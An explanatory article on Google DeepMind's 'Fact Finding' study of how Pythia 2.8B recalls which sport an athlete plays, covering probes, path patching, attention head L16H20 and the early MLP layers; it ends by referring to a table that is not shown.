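# How a Small Language Model Recalls Which Sport an Athlete Plays

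## The question, the model and the athlete task

When a prompt ends in "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the language model Pythia 2.8B continues with "basketball". The prompt doesn't mention basketball, so the link between the player and the sport must come from the model's weights, the 2.8 billion numbers set during training. The model has to get from the name to the sport by the end of the prompt. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how it does this, down to the individual neurons.

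Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the computations inside a trained neural network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding* in December 2023 as a series of five posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Neel Nanda led the research. Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on every part of it, János Kramár joined the two-week sprint that started the project and helped build its software, and Rohin Shah advised.

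### How a transformer processes the prompt

Pythia is a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. For example, " Jordan", including the space in front, is one token. The network then outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

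Each token first becomes a vector, a list of 2,560 numbers, which the model looks up in a table called the embedding. From there on every position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream. Pythia 2.8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31, and each layer changes the stream only by adding to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a second table, the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The final token in the Jordan prompt is " of", so anything the model recalls about Jordan at the position of his name has to reach the position of " of" before it can affect the answer.

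Only attention heads can move information from one token position to another. A head computes a weight for each earlier position and adds a linearly transformed, weighted mixture of the vectors there to the vector at the current position. Pythia 2.8B has 32 heads in each layer. Heads cannot use later positions, so the vector at " Michael" cannot contain anything about the " Jordan" that follows, but the vector at " Jordan" can contain information about " Michael". The last token of a name is therefore the earliest position where the whole name can be represented.

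An MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and moves nothing between positions. It consists of neurons, each with a vector w of input weights, a constant b and a vector v of output weights, and its output is a sum over all of them:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ GELU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ) vᵢ

The GELU curve stays near zero for negative inputs and approaches the input itself for large positive ones. A neuron therefore does little until the incoming vector x matches its input weights well enough, and then it pushes the residual stream in a fixed direction. For example, one could imagine a neuron that responds to this name at the " Jordan" position and pushes towards basketball. Each MLP layer in Pythia 2.8B has about 10,000 neurons, four times the number of dimensions in the residual stream, which is the usual ratio according to Elhage and colleagues. As Biderman, Schoelkopf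 and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pythia*, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer run in parallel, so neither receives the other's output until the next layer.

### Probes, ablation and path patching

Three techniques provide most of the evidence in the athlete study. The first is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal vectors. Here, the probe takes the residual stream at the last token of a name and computes a score each for baseball, basketball and football. Each score is a weighted sum of the vector's 2,560 numbers plus a constant, and the probe predicts the sport with the highest score. If a probe fails after layer 1 and succeeds after layer 6, something in layers 2 through 6 made the sport easy to read. Researchers have to test the probe on athletes they didn't use to fit it. The vectors have more dimensions than there are athletes, so a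 probe could reproduce almost any set of labels for the athletes it was fitted to, including wrong ones.

A good probe score is only modest evidence, because the sport might be readable from a vector even if the model doesn't use that information there. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade interpretability results on a scale from "the information is present" to "this explains the computation", and place successful probes near the bottom.

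Ablation tests whether the model uses a component, such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer, by replacing its output and checking whether the answer gets worse. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which is crude because that state may never occur when the model runs normally. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many prompts, which removes what is specific to Jordan but keeps what is common to all athletes. Resample ablation substitutes the output the same component produced for someone else. If a component carries the sport, giving it the value it had for George Brett, a baseball player, should move the answer for Jordan away from basketball.

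Ablating an early MLP layer doesn't show how the layer affects the answer. The layer might add to the final scores directly or feed a later head that does, and replacing its output everywhere disturbs both routes at once. Path patching tests each route separately. In one experiment, the Google DeepMind team paired each athlete with another from a different sport, such as Tim Duncan (basketball) with Brett (baseball). They took a head's output from the Brett prompt and inserted it into the Duncan prompt, but only along the connection from that head to the unembedding. Every other component still received the head's output from the Duncan prompt. The resulting change in the gap between the basketball and baseball logits measured the head's direct effect on the answer.

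### What earlier work had found

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had already used related techniques to study factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They corrupted the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with random noise, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones made it predict "Seattle" again. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP outputs contributed much more to this recovery than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLP modules of the middle layers store facts, and they conjectured that any one of those layers could store any given fact.

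Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, shifted the focus to earlier layers and to what happens after the lookup. In their account, early MLP layers first add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token. Information about the question then reaches the final position, where attention heads extract the requested attribute. They also decoded words from the subject's vector and measured what share were related to the subject. Switching off early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

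Nanda and colleagues started from this picture, which reflects the research of its time. Geva and colleagues had already noted a result by Peter Hase and others that made it harder to say where a fact is located, since one can change a fact by editing weights outside the places where tracing methods locate it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, later described recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models, whereas in the Qwen family the facts lie more in attention. Pythia's architecture largely follows that of GPT-3, so the older picture had a fair chance of fitting it. Findings about Pythia may not carry over to every other design.

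None of the earlier studies had analyzed the internal workings of the early MLP layers. Saying that these layers supply the sport identifies where in the network it comes from, but doesn't explain how the neurons there process an athlete's name.

### Superposition

Superposition was a reason to expect trouble at that level. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature, a property of the input such as "plays basketball", as a direction in the model's vector space. The further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space of 2,560 dimensions has room for only 2,560 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more features than that must let their directions overlap. This overlap is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) was the first paper to demonstrate it unambiguously, using toy networks, and warned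 that it was unclear how far the results would extend to real networks.

When features overlap, a readout for one also picks up others, which researchers call interference. Overlap can still be worthwhile, as the smallest case shows. Suppose a network stores two features in a single number, recording the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one. If only one occurs at a time, a readout that ignores negative values recovers the first perfectly, and a mirrored readout recovers the second. The readouts go wrong only when both features occur together and their values cancel. Shi and colleagues generalize this for two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a non-linear readout of this kind approaches perfect recovery, while the best linear readout still misses half the variance of each.

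Nanda and colleagues argued that facts about people suit this arrangement very well. A model never has to recall on the same token that Michael Jordan plays basketball and that Babe Ruth plays baseball, because one fact belongs on " Jordan" and the other on " Ruth". (There are two well-known Michael Jordans. Nanda and colleagues guess that the model either ignores the less famous one or looks up a blend of the two that later context clarifies.) There are also always more facts worth storing. A model needs to learn a procedure only once, such as how to complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", but each additional fact helps it predict more text, so training keeps pushing it to store more. GPT-3 has 4.7 million neurons, and Nanda and colleagues guess that it holds more facts than that, though nobody has counted.

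The standard way of tracing a circuit (a group of components that together carry out some computation) depends on sparsity. Researchers find the few components that most affect the output, then the few that most affect those, and work backwards. If thousands of neurons each contribute a little to thousands of facts, no such short list exists. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is a hypothesis about why. But Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when feature directions do not overlap, if those directions do not line up with individual neurons. A neuron that fires for forty unrelated athletes would therefore not be enough to show superposition.

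### Why names

Nanda and colleagues wanted a circuit that was spread over many neurons but still had a clear purpose, and they found one in how models process names. The embedding of a single token usually can't store a fact about a person, because different people share tokens. Adam Smith the economist shares a first name with Adam Driver and a surname with Will Smith, so neither "Adam" nor "Smith" alone identifies any of the three. The model has to combine the tokens, which interpretability researchers call detokenization. It must do the same for ordinary phrases such as "social security", which means something that neither word means alone. Earlier work had found signs that early MLP layers detokenize in superposition, and Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, suggested athletes' names as a good category in which to study it.

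Merely adding up the tokens is not enough, as a little algebra shows. Suppose the vector for a full name were the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, and suppose a linear function of that sum gave a basketball score. Then

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four parts. If Jordan and Duncan both score above some threshold, at least one of the two recombined names must score above it as well. A model that is to recall the two real players without also taking "Michael Duncan" for a basketball player needs something non-linear, in effect a logical AND: first name Michael and surname Jordan. The neurons of the MLP layers, with their GELU curves, are the natural place to look for it.

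An athlete's name can hint at the sport. Some surnames belong to only one famous athlete, so the token's embedding may already encode the sport, and a name's cultural origin makes some sports more likely than others. This is why a probe on the token embeddings alone beats chance. But these hints are far from enough for good accuracy, and for most athletes the model must have memorised the sport.

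### The model, the athletes and the filter

Pythia is a family of open models that Biderman and colleagues built for research of this kind. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same public text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens from a collection called the Pile. The Google DeepMind team chose the 2.8-billion-parameter version because it was the smallest that could do the task competently for many athletes.

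Every prompt had two lines. The first was always "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and the second was the same sentence about the athlete in question, cut off after "of". Giving one worked example is known as one-shot prompting, and it improved the model's performance considerably. Without the example, the model put much of its probability on "his" or "her", which fit the sentence but don't name a sport. The example used golf to avoid biasing the model towards baseball, basketball or American football, the three sports under study. The answer for each sport is a single token, so the model produces it in one prediction.

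The athletes came from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. The team tested the model on several thousand of them and kept the 1,500 for whom it assigned more than 50% probability to the correct sport.

This filter admits some athletes by luck, as the team acknowledged. Suppose the model has learned nothing about a thousand athletes and guesses one of the three sports at random for each. A filter that required only a correct answer would keep about 333 of them, and an investigator would then search the network for facts that are not there. A model that is only guessing will seldom assign more than half its probability to one sport, so the 50% threshold, which the team applied to the probability over the whole vocabulary, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The filter also makes the full model's accuracy 100% by construction on the athletes it keeps. When the team later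 reports that some stripped-down part of the network reaches, say, 85%, the figure measures how much of that accuracy remains on the selected athletes, not how many athletes Pythia can match to a sport overall.

Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that 1,500 facts are very few for working out what about 50,000 neurons do, which is the number in the five MLP layers to which the search eventually narrowed. A choice among three sports carries at most 1.6 bits of information, so all the answers together carry less than 2,400 bits, while a single neuron has 5,120 input and output weights. The team expected Pythia 2.8B to hold well over 50,000 facts of all kinds. Athletes' sports were a convenient subset, with many examples for each possible answer.

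### The aim and the verdict

A full explanation at the level of neurons would start from the weights and show which neurons respond to a given name, why they do, and how their outputs add up to the right sport. The Google DeepMind team traced the route from name to answer in three broad steps and ruled out the simplest account of the middle step, where the lookup happens, but it did not find out how the neurons there perform the lookup. After the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, the researchers had "essentially given up" and considered that they had fallen short of their main goal. In the third post, on the MLP layers, the team wrote that it had mostly failed at the ambitious version of its task. Nanda later reviewed the project on the forum and called the results "fairly negative". Nanda still counted the tracing of the circuit among the studies of factual recall that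 Nanda trusted most, while admitting to bias.

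## How the model reads the sport from the end of the name

The model predicts the sport at the last token of the prompt, " of", and the Google DeepMind team worked backwards from there. Each of the model's 32 layers has 32 attention heads and one MLP, so 1,056 components add to the residual stream at that position. The team first looked for the components that push the output towards the right sport directly, without later layers processing their output further.

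### Which components write the answer

The team path-patched each component's output at " of" along the direct route to the unembedding, pairing each athlete with a random one from another sport. For Tim Duncan paired with George Brett, the quantity to watch was

logit(" basketball") − logit(" baseball")

Suppose a head raises this difference by 2 in Duncan's prompt and lowers it by 1 in Brett's. Replacing the head's output in Duncan's prompt with its output from Brett's then reduces the difference by 3. A large drop indicates that the head is important.

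The logit difference is convenient because it is linear in the logits, so the contributions of separate components add up. However, anything that raises both sports equally cancels out, which hides part of the task, because the model also has to work out that the answer should be a sport. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts, and both prompts here ask for a sport. Chughtai and colleagues found that the MLP layers at the end of such prompts push up many sports at once, whoever the athlete is. A swap between Duncan and Brett cannot reveal that effect. The circuit the team traced explains how the model chooses among three sports, so it only partly explains why the model says "basketball".

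Restricting the swap to the direct route also avoids a known problem with ablation. When researchers disable an important head, other heads sometimes take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled head looked much less important than it was. If the changed output reaches only the unembedding, later heads don't receive it and so can't compensate.

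Few components had a meaningful direct effect, and the team looked closely at the six attention heads with the largest effects. The strongest was L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16), followed by L21H9. Some later MLP layers also mattered when the team counted their indirect effects, so the model processes the answer further, but the heads' outputs favored the right sport even without that processing.

The six heads attend from " of" mostly to the last token of the athlete's name. Otherwise they usually attend to the line break or to the marker at the start of the text. These are resting positions, needed because a head's attention weights must add up to one even when the head contributes nothing on a given prompt. Some heads also put noticeable weight on " plays", " sport" or " golf", and some matter only for certain sports. L19H24 is consistently important only for baseball players, and L22H17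 only for basketball players and some of the baseball players. The team did not investigate how those baseball players differ from the others.

*Fact Finding* scored heads by their effect on the logits, and *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives a general argument for doing so. Existing methods identify retrieval heads by where they attend, which works for heads that copy a word from the prompt but misses heads that transform what they read. The word "basketball" never occurs in the Jordan prompt, so the heads that produce it must transform what they read, and attention patterns alone would have been a poor guide to finding them.

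However, a head only applies a fixed linear map to the vector it reads and scales the result by an attention weight. If the output favors basketball, the vector at " Jordan" must already contain something that a linear map can turn into "basketball", or something that makes the head attend there specifically for basketball players. (L22H17 may do some of this selective attending, since Chughtai and colleagues report that it attends less to athletes from other sports.) In both cases, the model has determined the sport by the end of the name, before it reads " plays the sport of".

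### What feeds the six heads

The team then used path patching again to find which components at the last name token supply the six heads. This time the path was longer, running from one component at the name, through the values that one of the six heads reads there, to the logits. Patching this path changed only the content the head carried and left its attention weights alone.

For L21H9, by far the largest contribution came from L16H20, and the other four heads showed much the same pattern. L16H20 also writes to the final position. It can do both because a transformer applies every head at every position, with the same weights. At " of", L16H20 reads the vector at " Jordan" and adds the sport to the final residual stream, where it affects the answer directly. At " Jordan", it mostly attends to " Jordan" itself, so it reads the sport from that vector and adds it back to the same residual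 stream in a form that the other five heads use in later layers.

L16H20 in turn depends mainly on the earlier MLP layers at the same position, of which MLPs 8, 11 and 13 had particularly large effects. It depends less on a few earlier heads that also attend from the name token to itself.

Path patching of this kind is slow because it needs a separate run of the model for every pair of component and head. For quick checks, the team used an approximation. The model rescales each vector before a head reads it, and the approximation holds that scale fixed. This makes the whole route from the name's vector through a head to the logits linear, so a few matrix multiplications give every component's contribution at once.

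### A probe built from the weights

This linearity also let the team write down a probe for the sport without training one. Call the vector at the last name token x. L16H20 first multiplies x by a value matrix, which compresses its 2,560 numbers to 80, and then by an output matrix, which expands them back to 2,560. The product of these two matrices is the head's output-value matrix, W. W is 2,560 by 2,560, but its rank is at most 80, because, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes, the rank of this matrix in any attention head cannot exceed the head's internal dimension. L16H20 can therefore pass on at most 80 independent directions from x, and it does not pass on anything else x contains about Jordan.

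If the head puts all its attention on the name, it adds Wx to the vector at " of". The unembedding holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is the dot product of u with the final vector. The head's direct contribution to the logit of a sport s is then, up to scale,

u_s · (W x) = (Wᵀ u_s) · x

The right side groups the weights into Wᵀu_s, a list of 2,560 numbers that is the same for every athlete. Computing it for " baseball", " basketball" and " football" gives three directions, p_s, along which to measure x.

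The probe also needs a constant for each sport. All athletes' vectors have a lot in common, and this common part could give one sport a head start for everybody. The team removed it by subtracting the average vector x̄ before applying the weights:

score(s) = p_s · (x − x̄)

The predicted sport is the one with the highest score. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a related technique, which it traces to Elhage and colleagues. The technique multiplies W by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other to show how strongly a head maps each input token to each output token. For athletes, only the output side is useful, because the head reads a vector that earlier layers have already built from a whole name.

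The team replaced everything the model does from layer 16 onwards, which is half the network's layers, with this probe, which takes only three dot products. Accuracy fell from 100%, which the filter had guaranteed for the full model, to 98%, or about 30 mistakes in 1,500 athletes. The team attributed at least part of the loss to the probe always reading from the last token of the name, whereas L16H20 sometimes attends to an earlier one, such as the second to last. They conjectured that the model identifies some athletes before their names are complete, for example after four tokens out of five, and looks up the sport at that point.

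Chughtai and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to Pythia 2.8B, but across the whole vocabulary. Head L16H20 promoted "basketball" and "NBA" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" and "FIFA" for David Beckham, and "ATP" and "tennis" for Roger Federer. For Stephen Hawking, it promoted nothing with more than 1% confidence. They also found that such heads extract the sport even when the prompt is about a different attribute. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them still noticeably promote "basketball".

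### Why not just train a probe?

The Google DeepMind team used logistic regression to train a linear probe on the residual stream at the last name token. By layer 6, the probe identified the sport well for athletes it had not seen. When the team swapped two athletes' values for the part of the vector that the probe measures, the model's answers changed, which suggests that later layers use the same information.

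That test can succeed even if the model does not ordinarily compute the answer that way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that swapping part of a vector can activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. The team considered this mostly a danger when researchers choose directions by how strongly they affect the output. Logistic regression only finds directions that correlate with the labels, so it has no tendency to pick out dormant pathways. This seems right, but it is a reason to think the problem is unlikely, not a test for it.

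The probe from L16H20's weights has a clearer meaning than the logistic regression, because it consists of numbers that the model itself multiplies the vector by. It is also much harder to overfit. It leaves all 1,500 athletes available for clean tests, because none are needed for fitting.

The probe is not entirely independent of the data, though. The team needed labeled athletes to pick L16H20 from 1,024 heads and to compute the average vector for the centering. Still, choosing one head from a list is far less likely to succeed by accident than setting thousands of weights freely. The team also mentioned the shortcut of building such a probe from every head in the model and keeping the most accurate one. With so many candidates, one may do well by luck, so the team recommended testing the winner on held-out examples and checking that its head attends to the right place. Finding the heads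 with a direct effect first, as the team did, reduces the number of candidates.

The trained probe's main advantage is speed. To decide which layers to study, the team only had to know that the sport becomes readable after a few MLP layers, which they could establish with a logistic regression before doing any of the work on heads. They came to think probes were underrated in circuit analysis. In a later review of the project, Nanda listed the weights-derived probe among the new tricks he considered "widely useful", but said he had seen little work build on the project.

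Reading information from the outputs of single heads also works in more recent models. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to identify which of five relations, such as being someone's child, connects two people or things in a text. They tested four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Probes on the separate contributions of attention heads were right about 90% to 91% of the time, compared with 75% to 87% for probes on the full vector at the same point. This task differs from identifying an athlete's sport, because a relation is closer to "plays the sport of" than to "basketball". Popovič and Färber caution that analyzing a trained probe explains the probe's decisions, not the model's internal computation. That caution applies less to a probe built from L16H20, because the head's weights are part of that computation.

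### How early the sport can be read

L16H20 reads the vector in layer 16, but its three directions can also be applied to the same token earlier in the network. The Google DeepMind team did this layer by layer, each time subtracting the average vector for that layer. The vector that reaches layer 16 is the vector at some earlier layer plus everything the layers in between add. If each of those additions is replaced with its average over all athletes, only the earlier vector still differs from one athlete to another. Subtracting the average layer 16 vector then leaves exactly that earlier vector minus its own average. Probing the centered vector at layer 6 therefore measures how well L16H20 could do if the layers after layer 6 added nothing specific to the athlete.

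By layer 6 the probe was right for about 90% of the athletes, and by around layer 8 its accuracy had largely leveled off. The high score at layer 6 indicates that, for most athletes, the sport is already present in the form that L16H20 will use many layers later. A low score in an early layer would have been ambiguous, because the sport might have been present in directions that L16H20 does not read.

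MLPs 8, 11 and 13 contribute a lot to what L16H20 reads, which is strange if the sport is available by layer 6. The team hypothesizes that these MLPs perform signal boosting, strengthening a sport signal already in the residual stream rather than looking up the fact themselves.

A layer can matter a great deal without making any more answers correct. Suppose the model is choosing between two sports and the right one leads by 1 logit. The model then gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If later layers increase the lead to 3 logits, the probability rises to 95%. Accuracy stays the same because the right sport was already ahead, but the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, falls from 0.31 to 0.05. Training minimizes this loss, so it rewards the model for boosting a signal long after it has the right answer.

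The leveling-off fits this account but doesn't prove it. Accuracy would also level off if the later MLPs independently looked up the same sports a second time from what remains of the name in the residual stream. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what the later layers respond to. The Google DeepMind team has such evidence for one neuron in layer 5, which fires more for baseball players and pushes towards baseball through L16H20. They compared the direction this neuron reads with the direction it writes and found a cosine similarity of 0.46, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. So the neuron tends to fire more when the stream already contains some of what it adds, as a booster would. But the overlap is partial, and boosting is only part of what this neuron does.

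The same neuron shows how much the two measures can differ. When the team replaced the neuron's output with its average, the full model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of "baseball" fell from about 85% to 75%. That is a large effect for one neuron out of more than 300,000. But at 75%, "baseball" is still the model's first choice, so someone who counted only wrong answers could easily conclude that the neuron hardly matters.

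For this reason the team used different measures for different experiments. It normally preferred loss, but chose accuracy to judge its simplified readout. It expected the later heads mostly to boost the output of L16H20, so a readout without them would be less confident than the full model even when it picked the same sport. Measured by loss, that lower confidence would have looked like a failure to explain recall. When the team later cut connections between individual MLP layers to see whether they mattered, loss was more informative and accuracy moved much less, because many components contribute to each answer and removing one seldom changes which sport comes out on top.

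Other work on patching supports this caution. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* uses the logit difference as its main measure and argues that this measure reflects a patch's success better than the share of answers that flip. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that even two graded measures can disagree. For the same patches, the MLPs at the last token of the subject appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

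The 98% figure shows that three directions from one head are enough to pick the right sport for nearly every athlete in the set, but they do not account for how confident the full model is in its answer. Nanda and colleagues considered this sufficient for studying where the fact comes from. They argued that once a feature is linearly readable, researchers can study how it becomes so and ignore the rest of the circuit. In Pythia's case, this left the first seven of the 32 layers to study, at the tokens of the athlete's name.

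## How the name is assembled and the lookup isolated

The first seven layers of Pythia 2.8B contain 224 attention heads and seven MLPs, and all run at every position of the prompt. To study the lookup on its own, the Google DeepMind team removed as many of these parts as it could while checking that the sport could still be read at the end of the name. It started with the text before the name.

### The words before the name

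The prompt's first line gives Tiger Woods's sport as golf, so the model might look up Michael Jordan's sport only because the context indicates that a sport will be useful. Alternatively, it might look up the sport whenever the name appears, along with other stored facts about Jordan. In that case, the result would be what Nanda and colleagues call a multi-token embedding, a vector that works like the embedding of a single token but stands for a whole name.

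The team gave the model only a start marker and a name, such as George Brett. They then applied the probe built from the weights of head L16H20 to the residual stream at the last token of the name. Its accuracy fell a little, but it still identified the sport fairly well from the early layers. So the model looks up the sport even when nothing in the text suggests it will be needed.

The start marker kept " George" from being the first token. Language models often give the first token of a text an extremely large vector and treat it unusually, which would have distorted " George". Pythia's training did not include a dedicated start marker, so the team used the special token that separated training documents, which the model had already seen just before the beginning of a text.

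The lookup hardly seems to need the golf example, so the team guesses that the example instead shows the model that the answer should be a sport and raises the logits of all sports. The drop in accuracy suggests that earlier text has some influence, as it does on Pythia's early layers generally. But the drop was small enough for the team to delete every connection from the tokens before the name.

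### Attention after layer 1

The attention heads that assemble the name could do so gradually. For example, a head in layer 0 might fetch part of the name, an MLP might begin the lookup, and a head in layer 4 might fetch the rest. In that case nobody could study the MLPs separately from the attention heads.

The attention patterns suggested something simpler, since most heads from layer 2 onwards do not particularly attend to earlier tokens of the name. The team therefore mean-ablated all attention output from layer 2 onwards, so that these heads contributed the same vector for every athlete. Accuracy fell only slightly, but ablating the attention in layer 0 or layer 1 had a catastrophic effect on the lookup.

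This is what we would expect if the model first collects the tokens and then looks up the fact. However, the catastrophic result is weaker evidence than it seems, because early layers are fragile in general. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes that language models process text in four stages, starting with detokenization, and lists catastrophic sensitivity to deleting or swapping layers as a sign of that first stage. Damage to layer 0 would probably have ruined the lookup under almost any explanation of how it works. The small effect of removing the later attention is more informative, because if those heads had been fetching the first name, replacing their output with an average would have lost it.

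The team acknowledged that the two steps cannot be completely separate, because the last token's embedding often contains some hint of the sport before any head has run. They claim that much of the accuracy beyond this hint arises after the model has assembled the name.

Without the later attention, each layer has a simple form. Let x₂ be the vector that enters layer 2 at the last token of the name, x₃ the vector that enters layer 3, and so on. Then

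xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + MLPₖ(xₖ) + cₖ

where cₖ is the average attention output of layer k and is the same for every athlete. This describes a plain stack of MLPs. All the information it has about the athlete comes from x₂.

The team ended the stack at layer 6, but said that almost any layer from 4 to 15 would have worked. The reduced circuit matched the model better with each added layer, but the gains began to shrink around layer 5. With the context and the later attention removed, the L16H20 probe identified the right sport for 85% of athletes after layer 6 and 94% after layer 15.

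The later MLPs seem to do more than boost the signal, since accuracy improves from 85% to 94%, or by about 135 of the 1,500 athletes. Multiplying all three sport scores by the same factor would not change any answer, so for these athletes the later layers must change the scores relative to one another. They might move information about the sport into directions that L16H20 uses from directions that it doesn't, or they might look up some sports themselves. Ending at layer 6 makes the network easier to study but probably leaves out a small part of the recall.

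### MLP 0 as a second embedding table

The next task was to simplify the layers that produce x₂. These are the token embedding, plus the attention heads and MLPs in layers 0 and 1.

MLP 0 turned out to be easy to analyze because Pythia runs attention and MLPs in parallel, so MLP 0 receives only the embedding of the token at its own position. Its output at " Jordan" is the same whether the text is about Michael Jordan or the country of Jordan. In many other transformers, including GPT-2, each MLP also receives the output of the attention heads in its own layer, so MLP 0 at " Jordan" could already have information about " Michael".

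One could therefore run MLP 0 once for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and replace the layer with a table of the results. Unlike the other simplifications, this one is exact, so the model's outputs would not change. In effect, each token t has two embeddings, the ordinary e(t) and a second, m(t) = MLP₀(e(t)).

MLP 1 is the first MLP that can respond to the first name and the surname together, because it receives its input after the heads in layer 0 have run. The lookup could therefore in principle begin there. To test this, the team replaced MLP 1's output at the last name token in the full model with its output for another athlete, which had little effect on the logit difference between the two sports. In the reduced circuit, they replaced the output with its average, which lowered accuracy from 85% to 81% after layer 6 and from 94% to 90% after layer 15.

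The team considered this a small loss and removed MLP 1. The loss looks larger when counted in mistakes, since the number of athletes with the wrong sport after layer 15 rises from about 90 to about 150.

MLP 1 also seems to have a function that these figures don't measure. In a footnote to its later post on the MLP layers, the Google DeepMind team reports that MLP 1 seems to affect whether the extraction heads attend to a name, apparently by helping them detect that it belongs to an athlete, but does not seem important for determining which sport the athlete plays. Everyone in the test set is an athlete and the probe always reads from the name, so a circuit that could no longer tell athletes from other people would score just as well.

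### A two-token name as a sum

Without MLP 1, layers 0 and 1 only embed the tokens and move them to the end of the name. The team simplified this further for two-token names, such as " Michael" followed by " Jordan".

The remaining complication was that how strongly a head at " Jordan" attends to " Michael" depends on both tokens, so the first name's contribution varies with the surname. The team removed this dependence by freezing each head's attention at its average. Each head then always applies the same attention weight and the same output-value matrix to the activations at the first name.

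Let A₀ be the sum of the output-value matrices of all heads in layer 0, each multiplied by that head's average attention from the surname to the first name. Let A₁ be the same sum for layer 1. The heads in layer 0 find only the ordinary embedding at " Michael". By layer 1, MLP 0 has added the second embedding, so the heads there can pass on both. The surname is already in the right place and keeps its two embeddings unchanged. This gives two new tables, one for first names and one for surnames:

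first(t) = A₀ e(t) + A₁ (e(t) + m(t))

last(t) = e(t) + m(t)

The vector that enters layer 2 is then

x₂ = first(" Michael") + last(" Jordan") + c₁

where c₁ is the same for every name and comes from the start marker.

The two tables matter because some words can be either a first name or a surname. If the model added ordinary embeddings, "Michael Jordan" and "Jordan Michael" would produce the same vector. The matrices A₀ and A₁ transform the first name but not the surname, so later layers can tell "Duncan" as a first name from "Duncan" as a surname. The team calls this step token concatenation. The operation is addition, but the result preserves the order of the tokens, much as writing them side by side would.

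The sport is hard to predict from the sum alone. In Google DeepMind's post on the MLP layers, the team trained a logistic regression on these sums for 80% of the two-token athletes and tested it on the remaining 20%. It was correct about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The team attributes the difference to athletes with a distinctive token in their name. For the others, the MLPs have to supply the sport.

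For two-token names, removing MLP 1 had already lowered accuracy, and freezing the attention lowered it only a little further. The team suspected that longer names could also be written as a sum, with a separate table for each position, but did not pursue this.

### The effective model

Nanda and colleagues call what is left the effective model. For a first name t₁ and a surname t₂, the whole calculation is

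x₂ = first(t₁) + last(t₂) + c₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + MLPₖ(xₖ) + cₖ, for k = 2, 3, 4, 5, 6

score(s) = pₛ · (x₇ − x̄)

The last line is the readout from L16H20, where pₛ is the direction for each of the three sports and x̄ is the average vector. The team also replaced this readout with one trained by logistic regression.

For Michael Jordan, the calculation starts by looking up " Michael" in the table of first names and " Jordan" in the table of surnames, then adds the two vectors and the constant. The result goes into MLP 2. Leaving aside the rescaling before each MLP, a neuron there with input weights w computes

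w · x₂ = w · first(" Michael") + w · last(" Jordan") + w · c₁

and passes this number, plus its own constant, through the GELU curve. Up to this point, each name contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other. The curve is the first step that can act as the logical AND that the lookup needs.

MLP 2 adds its output to the sum, and MLP 3 receives the total. A neuron in MLP 3 can therefore respond to the original name vectors, to MLP 2's output, or to a mixture of both. The same happens in MLPs 4, 5 and 6. The vector that leaves layer 6, x₇, then gives a score for each sport, and basketball has the highest score if the lookup has worked.

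The five MLPs have about 262 million weights, slightly less than a tenth of the full model. They are small enough to study as a separate network, but the team extracted them from a pretrained language model instead of training them from scratch, so whatever lookup method they use emerged from ordinary training on text.

The effective model also makes it easy to test names that don't belong to anyone in particular. The athletes with two-token names have about 100 first names and about 100 surnames, which make roughly 10,000 combinations. Researchers can feed in "Keith Jordan" or "Michael Smith" and compare any neuron's response with its response to "Michael Jordan".

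The table shows how accurate the L16H20 readout was after each round of cuts.

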